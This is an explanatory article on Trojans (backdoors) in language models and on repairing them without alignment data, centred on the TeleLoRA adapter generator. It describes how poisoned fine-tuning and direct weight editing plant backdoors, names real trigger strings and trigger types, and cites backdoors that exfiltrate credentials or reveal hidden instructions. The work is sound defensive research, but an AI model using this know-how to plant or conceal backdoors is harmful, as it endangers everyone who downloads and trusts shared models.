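# Removing Trojans from a language model with fixes learned on other models

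## What is a Trojan in a language model, and what does a defender without alignment data have to work with?

A Trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour hidden in the weights of a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect. The trigger can be nearly anything an attacker can put in front of the model, such as a sticker on a stop sign for an image classifier or an odd phrase in a prompt for a language model. It must be rare. IARPA's *TrojAI*, the home page of a research programme that the US intelligence community ran on these attacks, explains that a trigger that turned up in normal use would spoil the model's ordinary performance and make its users suspicious.

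The usual way to remove a Trojan is to train the model further on prompts that contain the trigger, paired with the answers it should have given. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot write those prompts. Researchers have therefore tried to learn the repair from other models whose Trojans they know, or from Trojans they planted themselves, and then apply it to the model for which they lack examples.

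### How training plants a Trojan

A language model is a long calculation that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model then computes new lists of numbers, called activations, and the last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. The activations depend on the text, unlike the weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, each a prompt with the desired response. Each training step changes the weights slightly to make those responses more probable.

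An attacker can abuse this simply by adding examples. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, write the procedure out. The attacker takes a clean set of ordinary prompts and responses, D_clean, and adds a poisoned set, D_poison, in which every prompt carries the trigger and every response is the one the attacker wants. Training then looks for the weights θ that minimise

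$$-\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D_{\text{clean}}\,\cup\, D_{\text{poison}}} \log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

where p(y | x, θ) is the probability that the model gives to response y after prompt x. Nothing in the formula marks the poisoned pairs as special. But a model that gave the attacker's response everywhere would score badly on the clean pairs, and a model that never gave it would score badly on the poisoned ones. The trigger is what separates the two sets, so weights that do well on both make the response depend on the trigger. The clean pairs also hold the ordinary answers in place, which is why a test without the trigger finds nothing wrong.

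An attacker needs little poisoned data to plant a Trojan. Iwahana and colleagues used 200 poisoned pairs alongside 20,000 clean ones. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight harmless Trojans in a single model, each triggered by three unusual words. For instance, "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" makes the model continue an English text in French. Fifty training steps were enough, with each Trojan's trigger in 1% of the passages, or roughly 500 passages per Trojan. An attacker with access to the weights can edit them directly instead of training the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, describes BadEdit, an attack that computes a change to the weights from 15 clean samples and their poisoned counterparts. It often reached success rates near 100% on two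 older and fairly small models.

### One question, two answers

A reading-comprehension prompt might contain a short passage on the Øresund Bridge between Copenhagen and Malmö and ask when the bridge opened. The date is in the passage, and a clean model and a Trojaned one both answer "July 2000". If the words "mercury laboratory thermometer" are inserted somewhere in the middle of the prompt, both models still give that answer, but the Trojaned model then adds an advertisement for a toll tag that does not exist.

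The example is made up, but its elements come from real Trojans. Reese and colleagues report the phrase as a trigger from one round of the programme's contests. For a later attack, the organisers trained models to answer correctly and then advertise a fictional product. One such model wrote new advertisements to suit the user's question, beyond those in its training data, so a defender could not catch the Trojan by searching the output for a fixed string. The earlier design was easier to catch because it tied a fixed phrase to a fixed response, and the model had seen the phrase so often in training that it would complete "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer" unprompted.

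A defender who knew the trigger phrase could pair the triggered prompt with the answer the model should give, which is just "July 2000". Such pairs are alignment data. In *TeleLoRA*, Lin, Acharya and colleagues (2025) made 1,000 of them for each model they trained on. They took questions from SQuADv2, a public reading-comprehension dataset, and added the model's trigger or, where they had no trigger, a jailbreak prompt (a text designed to get around a model's refusals). They got the harmless answers by giving the same questions, without the added text, to the clean base model, which is the public model that was fine-tuned.

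One of the two measures of whether a repair has worked is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the trigger behaviour. The way to detect that behaviour depends on what it is. For the French Trojan, Bouger and colleagues appended the trigger to 1,000 fresh passages, let the model write 25 tokens after each, and ran a language-identification program on the result. Iwahana and colleagues studied Trojans that switch off a model's refusals. They tested 99 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful whenever a keyword search found no refusal in the response. This method counts a garbled answer as a success, so equal ASRs from the two papers would not mean equally dangerous models.

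The other measurement is benign performance, which is how well the model does on ordinary inputs. Reese and colleagues measure it with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. A defender needs to measure both ASR and benign performance, because it is easy to disable a Trojan by ruining the model. The TrojAI contest combined the two in a score called Fidelity, which multiplies the relative fall in ASR by the fraction of the original MMLU score that remains.

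Removing a Trojan can be quick with alignment data. Bouger and colleagues inserted a trigger into 1% of ordinary passages, kept the normal English continuation, and found that 20 training steps, with around 200 triggered passages in total, were largely enough to suppress the trigger. When they trained on the same kind of text without triggers as a control, the attack success rate (ASR) did not change on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose results they plot. Longer or differently designed training on clean text might do more, but the comparison indicates that the removal came from the triggered passages paired with normal continuations, which a defender usually lacks.

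### The model someone downloads

The defender lacks alignment data because of how models are shared. Companies and individuals publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and others fine-tune them and publish the results, mostly on the sharing site Hugging Face. Reese and colleagues describe how an attacker can exploit this by downloading a popular model, fine-tuning a Trojan into it and uploading it under a similar name. The next user gets the weights but usually not the training data, as Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) point out in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*. Only the attacker knows the trigger. According to IARPA, the Trojan may persist even after the user fine-tunes the model for their own purpose.

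How often Trojans occur in practice is unclear. Reese and colleagues say that hidden triggers have not yet been found in the wild, and that the programme's detectors found no coordinated attacks when run on models from public repositories. This offers little reassurance about large language models, because they also say that traditional detection is computationally infeasible for such models. The recipient of a model therefore often has to decide whether to repair it without knowing whether it contains a Trojan. Repairing a clean model reduces its performance somewhat and brings no benefit. Discarding every doubtful model is also unattractive, because a good fine-tuned model can be expensive to replace.

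Reese and colleagues sort the remedies into three families. Sample rejection refuses suspicious inputs, for example by comparing the model's outputs on a new input with those on known clean inputs. Input purification cleans the input before the model reads it. Blurring can remove a small, sharp trigger from an image, and paraphrasing may break up a trigger phrase in a text. Model correction changes the model itself. The first two leave the Trojan in the weights, so every copy of the model needs the filter for as long as it is in use. Attempts to borrow a fix from other models count as model correction because they alter what the model computes, not the prompt.

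A defender can correct a model without retraining all of it by using LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters. Each adapter is a small change added to one of the model's weight matrices. Training leaves the original matrix frozen and adjusts only two narrow matrices whose product has the same shape as the original. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a matrix of about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 20, the rank Lin and colleagues used, has 163,840 weights, or about 1% as many. After training, the defender can add the product into the original matrix, so the repaired model needs no more computation to run than before. Attackers can use LoRA too, and Iwahana and colleagues used it both to plant their Trojans and to remove them.

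### What "zero-shot" removes and what it leaves

Lin and colleagues call their aim zero-shot Trojan mitigation. The target model is the possibly Trojaned model that the defender wants to fix, and a repair is zero-shot if it uses no alignment data for that model at any stage. The repair may use alignment data for other models and ordinary harmless text. In the literature on prompting, "zero-shot" usually means instead that a model does a task without worked examples in its prompt.

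This also rules out knowing the trigger, although the definition does not mention it. A Trojaned model answers ordinary prompts normally, so a defender who knows the trigger can ask a question, keep the answer, and then add the trigger to the question. They can make as many alignment pairs as they need this way. Kim and colleagues call fine-tuning on such pairs overwrite fine-tuning, and offer an alternative that computes a change to the weights directly from the model's activations, without training. They assume the defender has neither the clean base model nor any training data but does know the trigger, so their method is not zero-shot. Repair is also no longer zero-shot if the defender succeeds in reconstructing the trigger by search, since they can then make alignment pairs. Reese and colleagues describe this search as computationally intensive and arguably the most successful approach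 to detection in the programme's contests.

The defender always has the target's weights. The table sets out what else may be at hand.

| What the defender may hold | What it makes possible | In zero-shot repair |
|---|---|---|
| The target's trigger | Setting off the Trojan at will and writing alignment data | Removed |
| Alignment data for the target | Training the Trojan away directly | Removed |
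| Ordinary harmless text | Recording the target's activations, checking for damage, fine-tuning on clean answers | Left |
| The clean base model | Comparing its weights with the target's, or blending the two | Left, if the defender can get it |
| Other models with known Trojans | Learning a repair there and carrying it over | Left |

Ordinary text is the easiest of these to get, and nearly every defence uses some. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that write by filling in blanked-out tokens, assumes the defender has little beyond the weights and perhaps a small set of verified clean samples. *Lethe* (2025) trains a separate benign model on such samples and merges it with the suspect one.

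A clean base model is more valuable, but the defender can be less sure of having one. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) describes Fine-mixing, which blends the suspect weights with clean pre-trained ones and then fine-tunes the mixture on a small clean dataset. This depends on the pre-trained weights being clean. *CleanGen* (2024) replaces suspicious tokens during generation with tokens from a reference model. It relies on the reference not sharing the target's Trojan, though in its tests a reference with a different attacker's Trojan still worked. If the attacker poisoned the base model before anyone fine-tuned it, comparing the base and fine-tuned models may not reveal the Trojan.

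Defenders also differ in whether they know what the Trojan does. Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows the attacker's aim, such as switching off refusals, but not the trigger. Knowing the aim helps the defender choose which kind of Trojan to practise on, and the definition of *zero-shot* above allows it. The defender in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

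That leaves other models with known Trojans, the only resource in the table that a defender can make, by poisoning a clean public model. *Plato's Form* (2026) starts from a collection of paired models, clean and backdoored, and distils from them a prototype of how a backdoor changes the weights. The TrojAI contest also gave its entrants a small collection of this kind. NIST, the US standards institute, lists two training models on its page for the language-model round, *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, one clean and one poisoned, which anyone could study at leisure. For each of the 21 hidden test models, an entrant's program received the model and an hour of computing time. It had no access to the test prompts, which contained the trigger at a random position.

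A zero-shot repair can require a lot of data. Lin and colleagues trained their system on eight models, with 1,000 alignment pairs for each. To repair a new model, the system still needs reference texts, which are ordinary sentences it runs through that model to record the activations. They found that about 50 were often enough.

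## Why does a fix learned on one model not simply work on another?

Reusing the alignment data that cleaned one Trojaned model to train another does little, because the data contain the first model's triggered prompts and the second model has a different trigger. Copying the finished LoRA adapter into the second model skips the training, but the adapter was also trained against the first model's trigger, and the activations inside the two networks do not line up.

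### Training on the wrong trigger

Suppose model A advertises a toll tag when the prompt contains "mercury laboratory thermometer", and model B does so when the prompt contains "copper evening violin". The defender knows only A's phrase, so they fine-tune B to give plain answers, such as "July 2000", to questions that contain that phrase.

Nothing in B's training tied the mercury phrase to an advertisement. B therefore answers "July 2000" and gives a probability of, say, 0.99 to ending the answer there, which is correct. Fine-tuning changes the weights according to how wrong the output was. With the usual loss, −log p, the error at the score z_k of each candidate token k is

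$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y]$$

where y is the correct token and the last term is 1 for that token and 0 for all others. B's error at the correct token is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. On the same prompt, A would put nearly all its probability on starting the advertisement. If it left 0.01 for ending the answer, its error would be −0.99. The training algorithm works out every change to the weights by passing this error back through the layers, so in B it starts from a signal about a hundred times weaker. The copper phrase appears nowhere in the data, so B never makes the mistake that the defender wants to correct, and its Trojan stays.

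A formula from Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, leads to the same conclusion. Let L_bd be the loss on the Trojan's own pairs of triggered prompt and attacker's response, so that a low value means a strong Trojan. After one small training step of size η on some other data,

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}}^{\top} G$$

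G is the gradient of the loss on those other data, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. G_bd is the gradient of L_bd. Zhan and colleagues apply the formula to ordinary benign data, but it also holds for borrowed alignment data. If the borrowed prompts cause almost no error, G is close to zero, and the Trojan's loss hardly changes, whatever G_bd is.

In real training, the borrowed answers may differ in wording from the ones B would have given, so some error remains, and training on it can weaken a Trojan. Zhan and colleagues planted a Trojan that made three coding models upload a file of credentials, then fine-tuned the models for 3,000 steps on ordinary programming work. ASR fell from 100% to 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model and to 7% in the 30-billion-parameter one. Reinforcement learning on further tasks did not remove the rest. But this weakening comes from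 training on ordinary work in general, so a defender could get it without borrowing any triggers.

The argument also assumes that B does not react to a trigger it was not trained on, which is mostly true. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained to switch from English to German after a trigger rarely switched for a different trigger that looked similar. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) gives more mixed results. It describes a contest to find the triggers of five Llama-2-7B models. Each trigger switched off its model's refusals, and a separate model scored how safe the answers were. One model scored 2.56 without a trigger, −6.12 with its own trigger and 2.38 with random strings. Another scored 2.78 without a trigger, −12.09 with its own and −0.50 with random strings.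 So an unfamiliar string can disturb a model enough to give training something to correct, though much less than the planted trigger does.

A defender can also create the missing error by planting a known trigger in B and then training it away. When Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, it usually removed the original Trojan too.

### Do two models ever share a trigger?

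According to Reese and colleagues, a fix learned on one model does not simply work on another because Trojans are specific to a model, and no two Trojaned models share their triggers and behaviours. They contrast this with jailbreaks. Unprotected models tend to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, so examples from one are useful for training another.

Models trained separately can learn the same Trojan from poisoned data. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into their training data. With 250 documents or more, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the same trigger. An attacker who plants such documents on the public web could therefore give the same Trojan to many models that share no weights. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *TUBA* that poisoned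 instruction data worked on several model families, including BLOOM, Llama and Gemma.

A poisoned base model also spreads a Trojan. The coding models of Zhan and colleagues represent this case, in which every developer who fine-tunes the base inherits the trigger, though in weakened form. Adapters can spread Trojans as well. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports that people can share malicious LoRA adapters and merge them with benign ones, and that the merged model keeps the backdoor.

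So the claim applies when attackers work separately, each with their own trigger, but not when models share a source of poison. In that case, a defender who learns one model's trigger should try it on the others. If it works, they no longer need a zero-shot repair. They still could not copy an adapter between two of the models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch, even though the trigger is the same.

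### The same network with its neurons in another order

Sometimes an adapter copied from one model does not fit another because their dimensions differ. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 activations, while Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and uses 2,304 activations. A matrix built for 4,096 activations cannot be multiplied by a vector of 2,304. It is also unclear which Gemma layer should receive a change learned for Llama's layer 30.

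Two models of identical shape can still disagree about which neuron does what. Take the last step of a toy network with three neurons and two output scores, the upper one for a plain answer and the lower one for an advertisement. In model A, neuron 1 responds to any question, neuron 2 to the trigger and neuron 3 to the date in the passage. On a triggered prompt their activations are 1, 2 and 3:

$$W_A h_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

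The advertisement scores 6 and the answer scores 4, so the advertisement wins. A defender with alignment data for A learns to set the second activation to zero, which lowers the advertisement's score to 0 and leaves the answer's at 4. Zeroing the second column of W_A has the same effect. This is a rank-one change, so a very small LoRA adapter can make it.

Model B is the same network with neurons 2 and 3 swapped, along with the weights that lead into and out of them:

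$$W_B h_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

B gives the same output as A on every prompt, so behavioural tests cannot tell them apart. But if the defender sets B's second activation to zero, the scores become 1 and 6. This removes the date and keeps the trigger, so the advertisement wins by more than before. The defender needed to remove B's third activation instead. In general, if a matrix P puts A's neurons into B's order and D is the fix for A, the fix for B is PDPᵀ.

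The order of a model's neurons depends on the random weights from which its training began. Three neurons have six possible orders, and for 4,096 neurons the number of orders has about 13,000 digits. An adapter generator such as Lin and colleagues' TeleLoRA must therefore reorder its output to match whenever the activations it receives are in a different order. Reordering alone is not enough for models trained separately, because they also compute somewhat different functions, and a neuron in one may have no counterpart in the other.

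### Models fine-tuned from one base

Fine-tunes of a common base model mostly avoid this problem, because they start with the same neurons in the same order and fine-tuning changes the weights only a little. Reese and colleagues report that the weights drifted very little when the programme planted Trojans in pre-trained models, whereas models trained from different random seeds differed considerably.

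The contest that Rando and colleagues describe shows how useful a common base is. All five models came from Llama-2-7B, and each had a different trigger string. The two best teams reasoned that poisoning would have changed the embeddings of the trigger's tokens, the lists of numbers that a model first uses to represent them. For each pair of models, the winning team ranked about 32,000 tokens by the distance between their two embeddings. For each model, it then kept the tokens that ranked in the top 1,000 in every comparison with another model. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. The runner-up found one trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly. This kind of comparison makes sense only if the 50th number in a token's embedding, for example, means the same thing in each model.

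A model can also be compared with one that is not its ancestor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared two of the contest's models with an instruction-tuned Llama built from the same base. The comparison did not recover the triggers, but it pointed to requests for help with terrorism, explosives and cyberattacks, where the models' refusals had been altered. Some of the difference was to be expected, because models tuned separately will refuse somewhat different things.

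The five models share a base but have different triggers, so an adapter that one learned from its own trigger would fit into the other four but could leave their Trojans in place. Copying has also done poorly where the trigger is not the obstacle. Reese and colleagues tried to transfer jailbreak resistance from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to a further fine-tuned version of it. They report that adapters generated by TeleLoRA did much better than copied ones, but give no figures.

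### Specific, agnostic and generated adapters

Lin and colleagues compare three ways of getting an adapter for a model. A *model-specific* adapter comes from training the target on its own alignment data, which the zero-shot defender lacks. A *model-agnostic* adapter comes from training the target on alignment data pooled from other models. The order of the neurons then does no harm, because training inside the target fits the adapter to the target's own coordinates. The wrong trigger is still a problem, since the target may make almost no error on the pooled data.

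A *generated* adapter comes from a separate network, which computes the adapter's weights from the target's activations on harmless text. This network was trained on other models for which alignment data existed. It needs no error signal from the target, so it can change the weights even though the target already answers the borrowed prompts correctly. But a Trojan is inactive on harmless text, so the activations may contain little or no information about the target's trigger. The network must therefore have learned a change that works against Trojans that were not in its training data.

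Lin and colleagues compared the three kinds of adapter on jailbreaks. They took eight models, assigned five different jailbreaks to each, and made 100 alignment examples for every jailbreak. They tested the adapters on unseen examples covering all 40 jailbreaks. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model would be choosing among at each step of the correct answer, so lower is better. The generated adapters scored 10.96, the model-specific ones 11.31 and the model-agnostic ones 11.86.

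The model-agnostic adapters came last, even though they had seen all 40 jailbreaks and the other adapters trained directly on the target had not. This is probably because many of the pooled examples did not suit the target model. The gaps are small, though, and the generator had trained on these same eight models. The result also concerns jailbreaks, which models tend to share, so it shows that a generator can combine what it learned from several models, but not that it can remove an unknown Trojan.

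### What counts as a trigger

The examples so far have mostly used fixed words or phrases as triggers, as the TrojAI contests did. Some of the contests' phrases were random combinations, which are easy to notice but rarely occur by accident. Others were common idioms, which go unnoticed, but an innocent user can set off the Trojan by writing one. Reese and colleagues note that the programme did not try text triggers that affect a whole input, such as a change of style, so the contest results are no evidence of whether a borrowed fix would work against them.

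In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, and a sufficiently long prompt makes the model reveal its hidden instructions. The Trojan still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned to classify news.

| Trigger | Example | What the model must detect |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase anywhere in the text | "mercury laboratory thermometer" (Reese and colleagues) | Particular tokens |
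| String at the end of the prompt | "ILoveAppleJuice" (Rando and colleagues) | Particular tokens in one place |
| Sentence and its translations | "I like this topic." (He and colleagues) | A meaning, at least in part |
| Concept | Computer science (Reese and colleagues) | The subject of the text |
| Language, place or style | French, Reykjavik, formal prose (Huang and colleagues) | A property of the request or its setting |
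| Length | A long enough input (*MetaBackdoor*) | The position of the tokens |

An attacker could presumably use letter case as well, since a model usually receives different tokens for a word in capitals.

These types overlap in ways that are hard to predict. He and colleagues poisoned only the Portuguese and Vietnamese parts of a training set, teaching BLOOM to answer with a line of abuse after the trigger sentence. They then translated that sentence into the other languages. The average ASR across all twelve languages was 71.3%, and it passed 98% in English, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, so the model had evidently learned more than a string of tokens. Position can matter even when the string stays the same. In Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, the trigger was a code comment that the attacker placed at random points in the conversation. After the ordinary fine-tuning,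 the trigger worked 20% of the time in random positions but only 2% in the first possible position.

How an attacker plants the Trojan may also matter. Fine-tuning can spread small changes over all the layers it trains. Direct editing, as Reese and colleagues describe it, changes chosen matrices in the middle of the network, treating them as a store of keys and values. The attacker runs a few texts containing the trigger through the model and records activations to use as the key. They then search for a second list of activations, the value, that makes the model produce the response they want. An equation gives the change to the matrix that maps the key to the value. In a later version of the method, the key represents a concept instead of a phrase. A fix learned only from fine-tuned Trojans may well change the wrong layers in an edited model.

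### What Trojans might have in common

Every Trojan requires the network to detect the trigger and then change its output. The table suggests that detectors have little in common, as a circuit that measures length doesn't help to recognise French. But the second step could be similar across Trojans, if networks tend to use the same internal mechanism to switch from ordinary behaviour to something else. A fix could then disable that mechanism without information about the trigger.

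Huang and colleagues offer some evidence that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it. They trained Trojans into Qwen3-8B, a model that could use tools, so that it first wrote a phrase acknowledging the trigger and then did something harmful, such as transferring money. In one repair, they taught it to acknowledge the trigger and decline. It then acknowledged the trigger every time but almost never took the harmful action. They also found traces of an original trigger in the middle layers of a repaired model that no longer acted on it.

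In 19 of the researchers' 115 experiments, planting another Trojan made the old trigger set off the new action. This would make sense if both triggers activated the same mechanism in the model. However, it happened mainly between triggers of the same type, such as two place names, and the researchers had used the same acknowledgement phrase for all triggers of a given type. The shared mechanism may therefore be a product of their training data.

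Rando and colleagues report a different hint from one of the contest's models, for which the winning team found a string that shared no tokens with the planted trigger and produced even more harmful answers. The string may have reached the Trojan's switch by another route. It may equally have been an ordinary jailbreak, since the Trojan's behaviour was a failure to refuse. Both findings also concern Trojans or triggers within a single model. For a fix to transfer between models, the switch would have to work in much the same way in both, and the fix would have to act on the right neurons even though they are ordered differently.

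## How does TeleLoRA generate a fix for a model it has not been trained on?

TeleLoRA is a small neural network that takes a language model's activations as input and generates LoRA adapters for that model. Lin and colleagues at the research institute SRI International published it in March 2025. To repair a model, the defender runs ordinary sentences through it and records the activations that enter each linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. TeleLoRA turns each layer's recorded activations into an adapter for that layer.

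### What the adapter does to a layer

A linear layer takes a list x of H activations, multiplies it by its weight matrix W and adds a fixed list of numbers b. With a TeleLoRA adapter, the layer instead computes

$$y = W(I + V^{\top}U)\,x + b$$

I is the identity matrix, which leaves x as it is. U and V make up the adapter. Each has r rows and H columns, where r is the adapter's rank. If u_i and v_i are the i-th rows of U and V, then W receives

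$$x + \sum_{i=1}^{r} (u_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

in place of x. The product u_i · x measures how much of a certain pattern x contains, and v_i is what the adapter adds to x for each unit of that pattern. If u_i has length 1 and v_i = −u_i, the adapter removes the pattern.

Suppose a layer has three input neurons, and the question about the Øresund Bridge produces the activations (1, 4, −3). Inserting the trigger adds five units of the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), which comes to (0, 3, 4), so the activations become (1, 7, 1). A rank-one adapter with U = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and V = (0, −0.6, −0.8) undoes this:

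$$(I + V^{\top}U)\,x = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.64 & -0.48 \\ 0 & -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 7 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 4 \\ -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The layer now gives the same output with the trigger as without it. The plain question passes through unchanged, because 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. But another harmless prompt might produce the activations (1, 4, 2), which contain four units of the same direction. The adapter turns these into (1, 1.6, −1.2), even though the prompt has no trigger. So this kind of repair damages benign performance to the extent that the model uses the removed direction for ordinary text.

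An ordinary LoRA adapter adds a product BA to the layer's weight matrix W, where A reads from the layer's input neurons and B writes to its output neurons. A network that generated A and B would have to get the order of both sets of neurons right. TeleLoRA's adapter reads from and writes to the input neurons only, and W then maps the change to the outputs. The recorded activations come from these input neurons, so they supply the order the adapter needs.

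### Following the order of the neurons

The generator is a function f. It takes a table X with N rows, one for each text, and H columns, one for each neuron, and it returns U and V. The defender could have run the texts in any order, so reordering the rows of X should make no difference to the adapter. This property is invariance. Reordering the neurons should make a difference, because a fix for one order does harm in another. If the columns of X change places, the columns of U and V should change places in the same way, which is called equivariance. With a permutation matrix P that reorders the columns,

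$$f(XP) = (UP,\ VP), \qquad (VP)^{\top}(UP) = P^{\top}(V^{\top}U)\,P$$

and the right-hand side is the original repair in the new order. The order of the adapter's own rows does not matter either, since the sum over i comes out the same as long as each u_i keeps its v_i.

A general-purpose network would have to learn all this from examples. Lin and colleagues build it into the network's structure, which also leaves far fewer numbers to learn. They show why with a Taylor series, which writes a function as a constant, plus multiples of the inputs, plus multiples of products of two inputs, and so on. A function of three inputs has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 coefficients up to that point. If the order of the inputs must not matter, the three coefficients of single inputs have to be equal, and so do the three coefficients of squares and the six of mixed products. That leaves four free numbers, α, β, γ and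 δ. If s is the sum of the inputs and t the sum of their squares, then

$$f(x) = \alpha + \beta s + \gamma t + \delta s^2 + \dots$$

For 4,096 inputs, the general function has 16,781,313 coefficients, while the symmetric one still has four. This difference matters because the network has only eight models to learn from.

An equivariant network needs a few more terms than this, but they are also sums and products that treat all texts alike and all neurons alike. In TeleLoRA, each cell of the table X represents one neuron's activation on one text and holds a short list of features. A layer of the generator applies the same small linear map to every cell, combines information across cells through pooling operations, and then applies a second small map. The code in Lin and colleagues' appendix has five such pooling operations for this kind of table.

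| Pooling operation | What a cell receives | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Its own value | 1 |
| Average over neurons | The mean of its text's row | 1 |
| Average over texts | The mean of its neuron's column | 1 |
| Product | One of its features multiplied by another | 2 |
| Triple product, XXᵀX | Its neuron's values on all texts, weighted by how similar those texts are to its own | 3 |

The triple product is the one that can relate particular texts to each other. Take two texts and two neurons:

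$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad XX^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad XX^{\top}X = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 2 \\ 6 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

XXᵀ compares every text with every other by summing over the neurons, so it stays the same if the two neurons swap places. Multiplying by X again restores one column per neuron, so swapping the columns of X swaps the columns of the result. The operation also exaggerates the strongest patterns in the activations, so a pattern three times as strong as another in X is 27 times as strong in XXᵀX. This helps the network pick out directions that run across many neurons, like (0, 0.6, 0.8) above. Lin and colleagues added the operation to an older symmetric design, the equivariant multilayer perceptron, which they considered too weak at such operations. Their theory also calls for two fifth-order products, but the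 printed code omits them.

The version that entered the TrojAI contest stacked 12 of these layers with a hidden size of 16. None of the small maps depends on the number of texts or neurons, so the same generator accepts a Llama layer with 4,096 inputs and a Gemma layer with 2,304. Reese and colleagues report that the generator has 30,000 learnable parameters. A single rank-20 adapter for a 4,096-neuron layer contains more than five times as many numbers.

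Symmetry is a disadvantage when models share a base, because the 50th neuron then means the same thing in each model and an equivariant network cannot use that. Reese and colleagues report a related result from Trojan detection. One method sorted the numbers in each weight matrix before classifying the model as clean or Trojaned, which makes neuron order irrelevant. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random Trojaned model above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. On image classifiers that researchers had trained from random weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one architecture and from 0.44 to 0.90 for another. On contest models, which typically started from pre-trained weights, it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 and from 0.98 to 0.81 for two architectures. Sorting is much cruder than TeleLoRA's network, which keeps the rows and columns intact,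 so symmetry probably hurts TeleLoRA less.

### How the texts become the rank

The network's final output is two tables, U₀ and V₀, each with H columns and one row for each of the N texts. Lin and colleagues draw r rows at random from each table to serve as U and V, presumably the same rows from both so that each u_i stays with its v_i. With 50 texts and a rank of 20, the adapter uses 20 of the 50 rows in each table. The other 30 texts still influence it because the pooling has mixed them into every row. Reordering the texts only shuffles the rows before the draw, so it does not change the odds of getting any particular adapter.

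The trick saves memory because the network does not need a separate dimension for the rank. It also means that the rank cannot exceed the number of texts unless rows repeat, and that two runs on the same model may produce different adapters. Lin and colleagues do not report how much the adapters' quality varies between draws.

### What harmless text can reveal about a Trojan

The generator receives only X from the target, not W or any triggered prompt. In the three-neuron example, suppose every reference text resembles the plain question and has no component along the trigger's direction, (0, 0.6, 0.8). The rows of XXᵀX are weighted sums of the rows of X, so they have no component along that direction either. The other pooling operations can produce new directions, but nothing in X favours the trigger's direction over any other.

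A rank-20 adapter can remove only 20 directions from a layer, which is too few to remove every direction that ordinary text leaves unused. Fifty texts span at most 50 directions, so a layer with 4,096 neurons has at least 4,046 unused ones. With three neurons, an adapter could remove all the unused directions, and so remove the trigger without identifying it.

An adapter could also strengthen the directions that ordinary text uses most, so that the trigger has relatively less influence. Or it could weaken a direction that ordinary text uses a little and Trojans use a lot, if different Trojans share a mechanism for switching behaviour. Lin and colleagues do not examine which of these, if any, their generator learned, although the case for expecting the method to work on unknown Trojans depends on it.

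SRI's detection work suggests how much triggered inputs can help. Reese and colleagues describe permutation-symmetric networks trained to tell Trojaned models from clean ones. Given histograms of a model's weights, the networks reached an AUC of 0.68 on a round of image classifiers and 0.67 on a round of malware detectors. Given histograms of the gradients that the model produced on triggered inputs, they reached 0.90 and 0.91. (On a harder round of object detectors, the AUC with gradients was 0.51, perhaps because the inputs failed to set off the Trojans.) Gradients and weights differ in other ways too, so the triggered inputs may not explain the whole gain, but TeleLoRA has to work without them.

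### Training the generator

To train the generator, Lin and colleagues looked for parameters φ that make the harmless answers probable in all the training models at once. If D_m is the alignment data for model m, θ_m its frozen weights and X_m its recorded activations, the quantity to minimise is

$$\sum_{m}\ \sum_{(q,a)\,\in\, D_m} -\log p\big(a \mid q,\ \theta_m,\ f_\varphi(X_m)\big)$$

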